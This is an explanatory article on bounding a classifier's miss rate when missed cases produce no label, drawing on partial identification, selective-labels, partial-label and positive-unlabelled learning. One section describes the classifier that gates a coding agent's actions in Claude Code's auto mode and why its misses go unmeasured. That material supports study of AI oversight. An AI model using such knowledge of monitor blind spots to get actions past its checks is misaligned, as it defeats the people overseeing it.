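# Estimating classifier error rates when missed cases produce no label

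## How a missed case leaves no label

A binary classifier marks some cases as belonging to a class of interest and lets the rest pass. Spam filters, fraud detectors and medical screening tests all work this way. Each can mark a harmless case or let through one it should have caught. The false negative rate is the share of cases in the class that the classifier lets pass.

Calculating a classifier's miss rate on a fully labelled test set takes one division. Estimating it in everyday use is much harder, because people check the cases that the classifier marks, which call for action, and mostly leave the rest alone. A missed case often prompts no complaint or review, so it looks like any harmless case in the records. Researchers in medicine, learning theory, and lending and bail each have their own name for this problem, which also affects call centres and the software that supervises AI agents.

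### The table of outcomes

A case is positive if it truly belongs to the class that the classifier should catch, and negative otherwise. It is flagged if the classifier marks it as positive, and unflagged otherwise. These two distinctions give four possible outcomes. In the running example, a classifier processes 1,000,000 cases and flags 1,000. Reviewers check all 1,000 flagged cases and confirm that 500 are positive, but nobody checks the other 999,000.

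| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 caught | 500 false alarms | 1,000 |
| Unflagged | *m* missed cases | 999,000 − *m* correct negatives | 999,000 |
| Total | 500 + *m* | 999,500 − *m* | 1,000,000 |

A missed case is a positive that the classifier left unflagged, and *m* is the unknown number of them. The basic rates all come from this table:

- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive: 500 / 1,000, or 50%.
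- Recall, which medicine calls sensitivity, is the share of all positives that the classifier flagged: 500 / (500 + *m*).
- The false negative rate, or miss rate, is the number of missed cases divided by all positives: *m* / (500 + *m*). It equals one minus recall.
- The false omission rate is the number of missed cases divided by all unflagged cases: *m* / 999,000.
- Prevalence is the share of all cases that are positive: (500 + *m*) / 1,000,000.

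Only precision has a known value. Emmert‐Streib, Moutari and Dehmer (2019) point out in *A comprehensive survey of error measures for evaluating binary decision making* that precision, recall and the two miss-related rates each use only half of the table. Precision uses the flagged row, which reviewers have checked. The miss rate uses the column of positives, so it also requires the number of positives in the unflagged row, which nobody knows. Checking the flagged cases more carefully does not provide that number.

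The false omission rate and the miss rate share a numerator, and it is easy to quote one as if it were the other. When positives are rare, that is a serious mistake. Here is what the running example would look like for several values of *m*:

| Missed cases (*m*) | False omission rate | Miss rate | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.005% | 9.1% | 0.055% |
| 500 | 0.05% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 4,500 | 0.45% | 90% | 0.5% |
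| 9,990 | 1% | 95.2% | 1.05% |

In the last row, the operator could truthfully say that 99% of the cases the classifier let pass were harmless, even though it would have missed more than 95% of the positives. The gap is so large because the number of missed cases per caught case in this example is almost 2,000 times the false omission rate (999,000 / 500).

A low false omission rate doesn't show much skill either. A classifier that flagged cases at random would have a false omission rate equal to the prevalence, which is 0.1% in the second row of the table. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* notes that predictive values, the family of rates that includes precision and the false omission rate, shift with prevalence, whereas researchers generally treat sensitivity as stable for a given test. When positives are common, the false omission rate can even exceed the miss rate.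 For example, if 900 of 1,000 cases are positive and a classifier flags 810 of those and nothing else, its miss rate is 10%, but its false omission rate is 90 / 190, or 47%.

### One-sided feedback

Feedback is one-sided when true labels arrive only for cases on one side of the classifier's decision. Learning theorists call this apple tasting, after a model that Helmbold, Littlestone and Long introduced in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (1992). In standard online learning, an algorithm accepts or rejects each case and then always receives the right answer, but in apple tasting it receives the answer only after accepting. The name comes from a toy problem in which a learner at a packaging plant judges apples by their looks and can find out whether one is bad only by tasting it. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) applies the idea to fraud, where investigating a transaction is the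 only way to get information about it promptly.

Other fields arrived at the same problem separately. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis, 2024) uses the term "partial feedback" when lenders see repayment only on the loans they grant. Medical statisticians speak of verification bias, which arises when only some patients receive the definitive test.

Which error stays hidden depends on whether the labels come from flagged or unflagged cases. In the bail decisions that motivate *The Selective Labels Problem*, a court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. Suppose a positive is a defendant who would fail to return, and a flag means detention. The court then sees the misses, because those defendants are released and don't return, but it can't identify the false alarms, because it never learns whether a detained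 defendant would have returned. The miss rate is hard to estimate only when labels come from flagged cases, as in the running example.

A careful record would at least show where labels are missing. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) includes such a record in its mathematical model. The learner's history gains the true label after a prediction of 1, and a star, meaning that no label arrived, after a prediction of 0. The theorist counts mistakes using a separate history that holds all the true labels.

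A working database may have no way to mark a label as missing. Suppose each case has a "confirmed incident" field that defaults to "no". An unflagged case never triggers a review, so the field stays at "no" even if an incident occurred. When an analyst later searches for unflagged cases with a confirmed incident, the search returns nothing and the dashboard shows zero false negatives, because the database has stored every miss as a correct negative.

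Dropping the unlabelled cases doesn't help either. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that the gap in recall between two demographic groups is always zero if an analyst computes it from accepted cases alone. Everyone in that subset has been accepted, so recall is 100% in both groups, however badly the decision-maker treated the people outside it. In the running example, only flagged cases have labels, so all 500 labelled positives were flagged. The computed miss rate is therefore 0% whether the analyst labels the unlabelled cases "no" or drops them.

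Comparing classifiers by their logged errors can therefore favor the worse one. Suppose that 1,000 of the million cases are truly positive, so that the classifier in the running example missed 500. A second classifier flags only 200 of the same million cases, of which 50 are positive. Its precision is 25% instead of 50%, and its recall is 5% instead of 50%. It makes 1,100 errors in total, against 1,000 for the first. But its log contains only 150 errors, all of them false alarms, while the first classifier's log contains 500. A classifier that flagged nothing would miss all 1,000 positive cases and log no errors.

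The problem can also compound. Organisations train new classifiers on old records, as Keswani and colleagues stress, and those records lack the outcomes of cases that earlier classifiers wrongly let pass. If the database has filled in "no" for these cases, the next classifier trains on them as examples of harmless cases.

### Two systems with this problem

Answering machine detection software determines whether a person or a machine has answered a call, and hangs up on machines. Call centres use it with a predictive dialler, which places calls in advance so that an answered one is ready when an agent comes free. Verint Consulting's *Final Report on Research into the Accuracy of Answer Machine Detection Technology* (2009), written for the British communications regulator Ofcom, explains the usual method. After pickup, the equipment measures the sound on the line for up to two seconds. A person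 tends to say a short "hello" and then wait, while a recorded greeting runs on, so a pause of perhaps 600 milliseconds within that window suggests a person. If the equipment classifies the call as machine-answered, it disconnects at once and leaves no message. When that classification is wrong, the person who answered hears silence, and no agent hears the call.

The telephone industry calls this error a "false positive" because the equipment is designed to detect machines. Here the labels come from calls that reach an agent, who can hear whether a person is speaking, so it is simpler to treat the live person as the positive and a call put through to an agent as flagged. The industry's "false positive" is then a missed case, and its "false negative", a machine put through to an agent, is a false alarm. Verint Consulting describes the missed people as "unknown" to the call centre. Because the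 system records them as answering machines, the 72-hour rule on call-backs doesn't apply to them, and the dialler may ring again within hours. The equipment is likely to misclassify the same greeting again, so the same person may receive a string of silent calls.

The other system is auto mode, a setting in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. In manual mode it asks before most such actions, and users approve 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve by reflex. In auto mode a classifier, rather than the user, approves or blocks actions. Recent versions start terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode by default, according to Claude Code Docs' *Choose a permission mode*.

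Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that many actions never reach the classifier, because fixed rules allow file reads, other tools that can't change anything, and edits inside the project folder. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier, which first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement and then reasons at length only about the actions it marked. A positive is a dangerous action that the user did not authorise. The classifier blocks the actions it flags, and a missed case is a positive that runs. Nobody reviews allowed actions before they run, because the setting is meant to spare the user that job.

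In auto mode, unlike in the running example, a block often brings no human verdict, because the agent usually looks for a safer route by itself. Even precision therefore needs a separate study. Labelled examples are also scarce. Anthropic gathered only 52 real dangerous actions for its original tests, from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Its published miss rates come from collected cases like these or from constructed ones, and none directly measures everything the classifier lets through.

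### Why the label is missing

What can be done about an unflagged case depends on why it has no label. Valdrighi and colleagues distinguish settings where the label never exists from those where it exists for every case but is hidden. Loan refusals are of the first kind, since a bank never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. (Here a positive is an applicant who would repay, and a flag is an approval.) The bank must either lend to some people it would otherwise refuse or rely on assumptions about how refused applicants resemble accepted ones. Keswani and colleagues take the first approach, with a method that approves some applicants from parts of the population where the bank has seen few outcomes. The bank accepts some defaults to get this information, but the method limits their share of approvals.

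In other cases, the label could be found, but nobody checks. A transaction that no one investigated was still either fraudulent or honest, and an investigator could review it today. Checking takes labour, so someone has to decide which unflagged cases to check and how many. The evidence may not last, though. If a dialler cuts a person off after a couple of seconds, only a recording can show afterwards that a person was on the line. A command that auto mode allowed is easier to judge later if someone has kept the session's transcript.

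Some labels arrive late and are often imprecise. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studies emergency patients who might have had acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Doctors can confirm it only with an invasive test, which most patients never have. For the untested patients, the researchers used major cardiac events over the following 30 days as a stand-in for missed diagnoses.

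Three models, trained on heart tracings from tested patients, predicted which patients would need a procedure to restore blood flow. Among tested patients, the models scored between 0.740 and 0.770, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Against the later events of untested patients, they scored between 0.381 and 0.478, which is worse than guessing. The two outcomes differ, so the scores are not strictly comparable. But models trained only on forms of the disease that show up in a heart tracing scored between 0.680 and 0.709 against those later events, which suggests that the events carry some signal.

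Late labels are an imperfect substitute. Some missed patients have no major event within 30 days, and some patients have one for other reasons. Anyone who relies on late labels has to wait for them, match them to the original cases, and allow for errors in both directions.

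## Bounds from records already held

An operator can use existing records to bound the miss rate before waiting for late labels or paying for new ones. Let TP be the number of confirmed positives ("true positives") and U the number of unflagged cases, which are 500 and 999,000 in the running example. The number of missed cases, *m*, could be any whole number from 0 to U, and the miss rate, *m* / (TP + *m*), rises with *m*. The miss rate therefore lies between 0 and U / (TP + U), which is 999,000 / 999,500, or 99.95%. These bounds assume only that the reviewers judged the flagged cases correctly.

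Records alone can give a narrower range when the classifier flags most cases. In the earlier example, the classifier flagged 810 of 1,000 cases, all of them positive. Only 190 cases remain, so the miss rate can't exceed 190 / 1,000, or 19%. But a classifier that looks for something rare usually flags very few cases, which puts the upper end of the range close to 100%.

An upper bound of 99.95% looks implausible, because it would mean that nearly every case was positive. Most operators would rightly reject it, but they would be relying on general knowledge rather than the records, and that knowledge doesn't show where the plausible values stop.

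### Two worlds with identical records

Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't narrow the range. In the example, the classifier flagged 1,000 of the million cases, and the reviewers, who see only flagged cases, confirmed 500 as positive. The miss rate is 0% if none of the unflagged cases are positive and 90% if 4,500 of them are. The database could be identical in both situations, because cases with the same recorded contents would get the same flags and the reviewers would confirm the same 500.

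Any formula applied to the database gives the same answer in both worlds. An answer of 0% is right in the first and 90 percentage points too low in the second. An answer of 45% is 45 points off in both, and no formula can guarantee a smaller error.

After a second month like the first, the database holds 2,000,000 cases, including 1,000 confirmed positives. The second world now has 9,000 missed cases and the first still has none, but both still produce the same records. The upper end of the range is 1,998,000 / 1,999,000, which is again 99.95%. The extra month improves the estimate of precision, because reviewers label every new flagged case, but it doesn't narrow the range, because the new unflagged cases have no labels.

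The classifier's scores alone can't establish how many positives lie below the cut-off for flagging. Suppose reviewers confirm 80% of the cases with the highest scores and 20% of those just above the cut-off. An analyst could fit a curve to these figures, extend it below the cut-off, and add up the positives it predicts there. But one curve might drop to zero below the cut-off while another levels off at 0.5%. Both can fit the reviewed cases equally well, yet over 999,000 unflagged cases they differ by almost 5,000 missed cases. The economist Charles Manski (1992) makes the general point in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* that if a fitted curve is wrong where there are no observations, researchers can't detect the error from the existing data and need a new way of sampling.

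### Bounds in place of estimates

Manski's work separates two reasons why data may fail to settle a question. Statistical imprecision shrinks as the sample grows, while an identification problem would remain even with an unlimited sample. The two worlds show that the miss rate has an identification problem.

The field that grew out of this work is called partial identification. In *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, Molinari (2020) describes a researcher starting with the data alone and working out every value of the unknown quantity that could have produced them. The researcher then adds assumptions step by step and reports how each one changes this set of possible values, called the identified range. With no assumption about the unflagged cases, the identified range for the miss rate is 0 to 99.95%.

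*Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (Manski, 1988) illustrates the method with a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. Interviewers spoke to 106 men in December 1985 and could find only 64 of them six months later. Of those 64, 21 had a home. If none of the 42 missing men had a home, the share with a home was 21 / 106, or 20%. If all of them did, it was 63 / 106, or 59%. The interviewers found 14 of the 31 women, and the range for women was 10% to 65%. The width of each range is the share of people whose outcome is missing.

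In the running example, labels are missing for 99.9% of the cases, so the same calculation puts prevalence between 0.05% and 99.95%.

The miss rate needs a different formula because the missing label determines whether a case counts as a positive. *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (Manski, 2003) also covers this situation. Let *p* be the unknown false omission rate, the share of unflagged cases that are positive. When all of a classifier's flagged cases have labels, the general result reduces to a miss rate of *p*U / (TP + *p*U). With no further assumption, *p* can be anything from 0 to 1, which gives the same range as before.

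Some apparently neutral practices assume a value for *p* in this formula. Reporting zero false negatives on a dashboard assumes that *p* is 0. Assuming that labels are missing at random, so that unflagged cases are as likely to be positive as flagged ones, sets *p* to 50% and gives a miss rate of 99.9%. Both values fall within the range, but neither is based on evidence about any unflagged case.

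Recent work applies this reasoning to classifiers. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, point out that the error rate measured on labelled cases need not approach the overall error rate, however many cases there are. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the trade-off between accuracy and fairness when some labels are missing. Even for a single fixed algorithm, the data only narrow its expected losses to a range. A fairness measure that depends only on the decisions and people's recorded characteristics needs no labels, so the data determine its exact value, but they give only a range for the accuracy measures.

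### Infection rates in April 2020

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities mostly tested people who had symptoms or had been in contact with a known case. Confirmed cases were therefore weak evidence about infection in the rest of the population. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, used the records to bound the infection rate in Illinois, New York and Italy. By April 6, 2020, these places had tested 0.5%, 1.7% and 1.2% of their populations. With no assumption about untested people, the range for the infection rate was more than 98 percentage points wide in all three.

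The researchers then added two assumptions. The first was that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, which is plausible given who got tests. The second was that every positive result was right, while between 10% and 40% of negative results were wrong. In Illinois, 19.5% of tests were positive. At most 40% of the other 80.5% were wrong, so at most 51.7% of tested people were infected. By the first assumption, the rate among untested people was no higher. The range for the whole state shrank to between 0.1% and 51.7%. The range was 0.8% to 64.5% for New York and 0.3% to 51% for Italy.

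These ranges are still wide, but they were enough to contradict one kind of published figure. In Italy, deaths came to 12.5% of confirmed infections. Because there had to be more infections than were confirmed, Manski and Molinari could put the death rate among all infected people at no more than 8.6%. This bound assumes that at least 10% of negative results were wrong, but it doesn't require knowing the infection rate.

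The first assumption narrows the range for a miss rate much less than the range for prevalence. Suppose that unflagged cases in the running example are no more likely to be positive than flagged ones, as should be true of any classifier with some skill. Half of the flagged cases are positive, so *p* is at most 50%, and the range for prevalence shrinks by about half, as it did for infections. But the upper end of the miss rate only falls from 99.95% to 99.9%. There are almost 2,000 unflagged cases for every confirmed positive, so the miss rate is already 99% when *p* is 5%, and an upper limit on *p* is useful only if it is very small.

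### Caps and floors on prevalence

An upper bound on prevalence gives one such limit. If at most 0.1% of the million cases are positive, there are at most 1,000 positives. The classifier caught 500 of them, so it missed at most 500, and the miss rate is at most 50%. In general, if *N* is the number of cases and *c* is the highest possible prevalence, the miss rate is at most 1 − TP / (*cN*).

| Prevalence at most | Missed cases at most | Miss rate at most |
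|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.06% | 100 | 16.7% |
| 0.1% | 500 | 50% |
| 0.2% | 1,500 | 75% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 95% |

A cap on prevalence limits the miss rate tightly only if it is close to the share of cases already confirmed positive. That share is 0.05% here, so an operator who is sure that no more than 1% of cases are positive can lower the upper bound on the miss rate only to 95%. To guarantee a miss rate below 17%, the operator would have to know that prevalence is no higher than 0.06%.

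The guarantee also depends on the cap being correct. If the operator assumes 0.1% and the truth is 0.2%, the actual miss rate is 75%, well outside the stated range. The records can show that a cap is too low only if it is below 0.05%, because there would then be more confirmed positives than the cap allows. Conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. His later paper *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026) criticises researchers who respond to this trade-off by adopting assumptions they can't defend, just to report a single number.

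Taking the cap from the classifier's own history would be circular. If last year's records show that 0.05% of cases were positive, that figure counts only the positives the classifier caught, so using it as a cap gives a miss rate of 0% however many positives the classifier missed. A cap needs a source that doesn't depend on the classifier's flags, such as a survey or a check of unflagged cases.

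Many methods for evaluating classifiers with incomplete labels depend on knowing the share of positives among the unlabelled cases. *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Claesen, De Smet and colleagues, 2015) shows how to estimate the full confusion matrix once that share is known. The method also assumes that the known positives are a random sample of all positives, which isn't true when the classifier itself found them.

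A lower bound on prevalence instead gives a lower bound on the miss rate, and existing records can sometimes supply one. Suppose the operator has been randomly assigning each case to one of two classifier settings. Under the strict setting, as in the running example, reviewers confirm 0.05% of all cases as positive. The looser setting flags many more cases, and reviewers confirm 0.3% of all the cases it handles as positive, so prevalence there is at least 0.3%. Because assignment was random, prevalence should be about the same under the strict setting. The strict setting has therefore caught at most 0.05 / 0.3, or 16.7%, of its positives, which puts its miss rate at 83.3% or more.

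Chen and colleagues apply a more elaborate version of this idea to decisions by several people, such as judges who differ in how readily they grant bail. If defendants reach judges at random, the lenient judges' records contain information about the kind of defendant whom strict judges detain. Each decision-maker's records give a range, and the true value must lie within every range. This is called an intersection bound in partial identification. Manski gives the example of three clinicians whose records give ranges of 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100% for patients' chance of survival. If their patients have the same underlying chance, it must be between 50% and 60%.

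Using two classifier settings, however, usefully tightens only the lower bound on the miss rate. The looser setting still leaves most cases unflagged, so the upper bound for the strict setting stays at about 99.95%.

### Complaints and user reports

Even when nobody reviews unflagged cases systematically, other people may come across them. Users of a social network, for example, report posts they think break the rules, including some that the platform's classifier let pass. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who all work at Meta, work out what such reports imply about recall. The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't evaluate the method on any platform's records.

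Their argument uses three quantities:

- T is the number of correct removals, meaning posts that broke the rules and that the platform's automated system took down.
- C is the number of distinct posts that the system left up and the platform later removed after a user report. The second decision must rest on the same evidence, the same policy and the same standard as the first.
- δ (delta) is the share of the posts counted in C that weren't really misses, for example because the reviewer who removed them made a mistake.

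At least (1 − δ)C posts are then known misses. Recall is T divided by the sum of T and all misses, so it is at most T / (T + (1 − δ)C).

In the running example, T is 500. Suppose the operator has also confirmed 100 reports about unflagged cases and believes that at most 10% of these confirmations are wrong. That leaves at least 90 real misses, so recall is at most 500 / 590, or 84.7%, and the miss rate is at least 15.3%. If the operator also trusts the prevalence cap of 0.1%, the miss rate lies between 15.3% and 50%.

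The usual objection to user reports is that neither the people who report nor the posts they report are typical. That is a good reason not to use reports to estimate the total number of misses. If users report 18% of misses, the 90 known misses imply a total of 500, and if they report 2%, the total is 4,500. The records don't contain the reporting rate, so they can't be used to determine which total is right.

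The lower bound holds at any reporting rate, because the genuinely missed posts that users report are a subset of all missed posts. If users report only the most blatant violations, or only those in one language, C will be smaller and the bound will be weaker, but it will still hold. An operator also doesn't have to wait until all the reports are in, because a partial count gives a valid bound and later reports can only raise it.

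Counting errors can make the bound false, though. Ten reports about one post are evidence of one miss, so the operator has to remove duplicates. The operator also has to exclude posts that became forbidden only after a policy change, because they weren't misses when the classifier let them pass. The reports must also concern the same cases as T. If T covers January's posts and C includes posts from December that users reported in January, the formula mixes two populations.

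Errors in δ also affect the bound, and its value is often a guess. For a similar bound based on successful appeals against removals, Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing the value at which the conclusion would fail, and the same approach works here. Suppose the operator has promised a miss rate of no more than 10%. With 500 correct detections, that allows at most 55 misses. The operator therefore broke the promise unless about 44% or more of the 100 confirmed reports were mistaken. A reader can judge whether that is plausible without knowing δ exactly.

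Leaving removals out of the count T makes recall look worse than it is. A platform often removes posts in several ways. One classifier may act when a user uploads a post, a periodic sweep may find others, and action against an account may remove everything it posted. Suppose that in the running example a separate sweep had removed another 400 posts that broke the same rules. The platform as a whole would have caught 900 violations, and its miss rate would be at least 90 / 990, or 9.1%. If T omits the sweep, the formula gives 15.3%, which could be higher than the platform's true miss rate. Agarwal and colleagues consider this the weakest point of the recall bound. An operator has to list every process that removes violating posts and show that any process left out of T removes no relevant posts.

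This assumes the question is about the whole platform. If it is about a single classifier, a post that the classifier let pass and a later sweep removed is a miss that lowers the classifier's recall.

T can also be wrong if it is estimated from a sample. In the running example, reviewers checked every flagged case, but a platform that removes a million posts will probably check only some of them. Agarwal and colleagues give a small example of how this can produce a maximum recall that is too low. A system makes 100 removals, all of them correct, and misses 5 posts, which users report. Its true recall is 100 / 105, or 95.2%. If the operator estimates from a sample that only 95 of the removals were correct, the formula gives a maximum of 95 / 100, or 95%, which is below the true recall. The operator should therefore use the highest plausible value of T.

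The simplest upper bound on T is the total number of removals. In another of their examples, a platform removes 1,000,000 posts and later confirms 140,000 misses through reports. Even if every removal was correct, recall is at most 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 87.7%. Using a sample to bound precision only lowers this to 87.6%. Either way, the platform can't have met a 95% recall target.

A bound like this is most useful for testing a specific promise. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish accuracy indicators for their automated moderation, and the official template mentions precision and recall. Agarwal and colleagues note that platforms don't have to set a target in advance under these rules, so there may be no commitment to test the bound against.

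### Why an absence of reports proves nothing

If nobody reports a missed post, C is 0 and the formula gives only an upper bound of 100% on recall, which holds for every classifier. There may be no reports because the classifier missed nothing, or because nobody saw the missed posts, recognised them as violations or bothered to report them. Members of a private group who welcome forbidden material are unlikely to report it.

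C will also be smaller if the operator rejects more reports, even if it catches no more violations. Reviewers may also misread a rule in the same way as the classifier, in which case they will dismiss valid reports about the posts it tends to miss. Agarwal and colleagues therefore want an operator in this position to report that it found no contradiction, not that the system is working well. They also reject using the overlap between two sources of detected errors to estimate the total number of errors, because obvious errors are likely to appear in both.

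Each genuine report adds a known miss and raises the lower end of the range. To lower the upper end, the operator would need evidence that particular unflagged cases are harmless, but the records contain none because nobody has checked those cases. If a classifier flags only a small share of cases, the operator can therefore use existing records to show that it is bad but not that it is good. To show that it is good, the operator must either defend an assumption, such as a cap on prevalence, or obtain labels for some of the unflagged cases.

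## What partial-label and positive-unlabelled learning can recover

Two branches of machine learning theory, partial-label learning and positive-unlabelled learning, seem to offer a way to estimate the miss rate without new checks. The first deals with ambiguous labels, and the second with data in which only some positives have labels. Researchers have proved for each that a learner can recover the truth under certain conditions, so an operator needs to know whether unflagged cases meet those conditions.

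### Sets of candidate labels

In partial-label learning, each training case comes with a set of candidate labels, one of which is true. *Learning from Partial Labels* (Cour, Sapp and Taskar, 2011) uses the example of naming faces in a television series. A screenplay shows which characters are in a scene but not whose face is whose, so each face gets the names of everyone present. Because the cast changes from scene to scene, a learner can identify the name that keeps appearing with each face. Trained on such sets from 16 episodes of *Lost*, their classifier had an error rate of 6% with 8 possible names and 13% with 32.

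An analyst with this kind of data can't observe the true error rate, but can count how often the classifier picks a label outside the candidate set. Every such pick is an error. Other errors stay hidden, because a wrong label can also be in the set. How many stay hidden depends on the ambiguity degree, ε, which is the greatest chance that a given wrong label accompanies the true one, over all labels and all kinds of case. Cour and colleagues prove that

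observed error ≤ true error ≤ observed error / (1 − ε).

If ε is 0, each set contains only the true label and the two error rates are equal. If ε is 0.5, the true error is at most twice the observed one. If ε is 1, the formula divides by zero and gives no upper bound. In that case, some wrong label always accompanies the true one for some kind of case, and no amount of data can separate the two labels.

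Liu and Dietterich (2014), in *Learnability of the Superset Label Learning Problem*, work out how many training cases are enough when ε is below 1, assuming that the learner's possible classifiers include a perfect one. This number is more than 13 times as large as with unambiguous labels when ε is 0.9, and more than 138 times when ε is 0.99. It grows without limit as ε approaches 1.

### An unflagged case carries both labels

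With only two classes, a candidate set contains either the true label alone or both labels, in which case it provides no information. *Partial-Label Learning with Conformal Candidate Cleaning* (2025) excludes the two-class case by defining the problem for three or more classes.

In the running example, each of the 999,000 unchecked cases has the label set {positive, negative}, whichever label is true. The wrong label therefore always appears alongside the true one, so the ambiguity degree is 1 and the guarantee does not apply.

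The observed error on these 999,000 cases is zero for every possible classifier, because both positive and negative are in the set of labels allowed for each case. Liu and Dietterich prove that a learner that minimises observed errors is unreliable if any classifier available to it makes real errors but no observable ones.

Cour and colleagues also prove a version of their bound for each label separately. For the positive label, it bounds the miss rate by the share of positives on which the classifier visibly errs, divided by 1 − ε. In the running example, that share is zero because reviewers see only the positives that the classifier caught. Since 1 − ε is also zero, the bound is 0 / 0 and places no limit on the miss rate.

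Another version sets aside the most ambiguous cases and adds their share of the total to the upper bound. Here that share is 99.9%. The 500 false alarms, which are the only observed errors, make up another 0.05% of all cases, so the classifier's overall error rate is at most 99.95%. This is just the worst case, in which every unflagged case is a miss. Cour and colleagues call their bounds "essentially vacuous" for data in which some cases have labels and others have none.

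Even a small chance of review for each unflagged case would restore the guarantee. If that chance were 1%, ε for the positive label would be 0.99, and the miss rate would be at most 100 times the share of positives that reviewers found to be misses.

### Weaker conditions and their price

More recent theory relaxes the condition on the ambiguity degree. *Learnability with Partial Labels and Adaptive Nearest Neighbors* (Errandonea, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) establishes exactly when candidate sets contain enough information to recover the most likely label. Each true label has a list of probabilities, one for every possible candidate set. Recovery is possible if and only if these lists are linearly independent for every kind of case, meaning no list is a weighted sum of the others. With two labels, the lists only need to differ.

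An unflagged case that nobody checks has the candidate label set {positive, negative} with probability 1, whether it is truly positive or negative. Such cases therefore fail the condition, which is necessary as well as sufficient, so a better algorithm wouldn't help.

The condition is easy to meet once the records contain some information about misses. If users report 18% of missed cases and never report harmless ones, a missed case carries the set {positive} 18% of the time, while a harmless one always carries both labels. The probabilities of the label sets differ between the two kinds of case, so recovery is possible in principle. In practice, the analyst has to know exactly how the sets arise. Here that means knowing the reporting rate, which the records don't contain.

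Errandonea and colleagues call such detailed knowledge highly unrealistic and instead assume that the most likely label for each kind of case is also the one that appears most often in its candidate sets. They give an algorithm that reaches the lowest possible error rate under this condition, and prove that no algorithm can do so under broader conditions. Among unflagged cases, both labels appear in every set and therefore tie, so the condition would hold only if each of these cases were equally likely to be positive or negative.

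Pukdee, Ke and Gupta (2025), in *Learning from Interval Targets*, don't use the ambiguity degree, but they predict numbers rather than classes. Their training data give a lower and an upper limit for each number. They assume that the number can't change quickly between similar cases, so tight limits on one case also narrow the possible values for those near it. Their method depends on this smoothness assumption, and an error term remains however much data the learner has.

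The same idea does little to narrow the range of possible miss rates. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, the classifier flags cases scoring 90 or more, and 20% of the cases at 90 are positive. Suppose also that this share changes by at most 2 percentage points per point of score. Then between 10% and 30% of cases at a score of 85 are positive. At 80 the range is 0% to 40%, and at 50 and below it is 0% to 100%. When positives are rare, most cases probably have low scores, where the assumption rules out nothing. A stricter limit on the rate of change would narrow the range, but labels from above the cut-off can't be used to check whether that limit holds below it.

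### Estimating recall from positives alone

Positive-unlabelled learning began with data that contain no confirmed negatives. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) describes a database of more than 4,000 proteins that help carry signals across cell membranes. No one keeps a list of proteins outside this class, so a protein missing from the database may not belong to the class, or biologists may not have added it yet.

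Elkan and Noto assume that the labelled positives are a random draw from all positives. Formally, every positive has the same chance *c* of having a label, whatever its features. For a case with features *x*, it follows that

P(labelled | *x*) = *c* × P(positive | *x*).

An analyst can therefore train an ordinary classifier to tell labelled cases from unlabelled ones and divide its output by *c* to get the probability that a case is positive.

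The assumption is even more useful for evaluating an existing classifier. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, point out that recall can be estimated as the share of labelled positives that the classifier flags. Recall concerns only positives, so a random sample of them is enough, and the analyst doesn't need confirmed negatives or the prevalence.

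Suppose an operator obtains 200 positives from a source unconnected with the classifier and checks whether the classifier flagged each one. It flagged 170 and missed 30, so the estimated miss rate is 30 / 200, or 15%. If the 200 are a random sample of all positives, the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 21%. The calculation doesn't use the 999,000 unflagged cases. In the running example, if the classifier caught 500 positives and these were 85% of the total, there were about 588 positives, and it missed about 88.

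This result is far better than the range of 0% to 99.95% that the records alone allow, and the improvement comes entirely from the assumption about the 200 positives. Some of them may actually be negatives. Jain and colleagues give a correction for this, which is simple to interpret when the classifier rarely flags negatives. If 10 of the 200 were ordinary negatives, they would almost certainly be among the 30 apparent misses, so the corrected miss rate would be 20 out of 190, or 10.5%. The correction requires knowing the share of mistaken labels.

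Selection bias is a more serious problem. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) notes that it affects most positive-unlabelled data, for example because the labelled cases are more obviously positive. Claesen and colleagues give the example of health insurance records, in which many people with diabetes have no diagnosis. If those with a diagnosis tend to have more severe disease, a classifier will probably recognise them more easily than the rest, so its recall on them will overstate its recall on everyone with diabetes.

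The error can be large. If a missed positive was half as likely as a caught one to be among the 200, the 30 misses should count as 60, and the miss rate is 60 / 230, or 26%. If it was a tenth as likely, the miss rate is 300 / 470, or 64%. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) proposes a weaker assumption that lets the chance of a label vary with a case's recorded features, which makes statistical correction possible.

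Known positives can come from a source that is independent of the classifier and still not represent positives in general. Suppose police seize one fraudster's records, which list 200 fraudulent card payments. The bank's classifier played no part in finding them. But if the fraudster used the same trick every time, the classifier may have caught nearly all of the payments or almost none, and either result would be weak evidence of how well it catches other kinds of fraud.

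### When the classifier found the positives

The easiest known positives to get are usually the classifier's own confirmed flags. With these, the formula gives a miss rate of 0%, as the operator's log did, however many positives the classifier missed.

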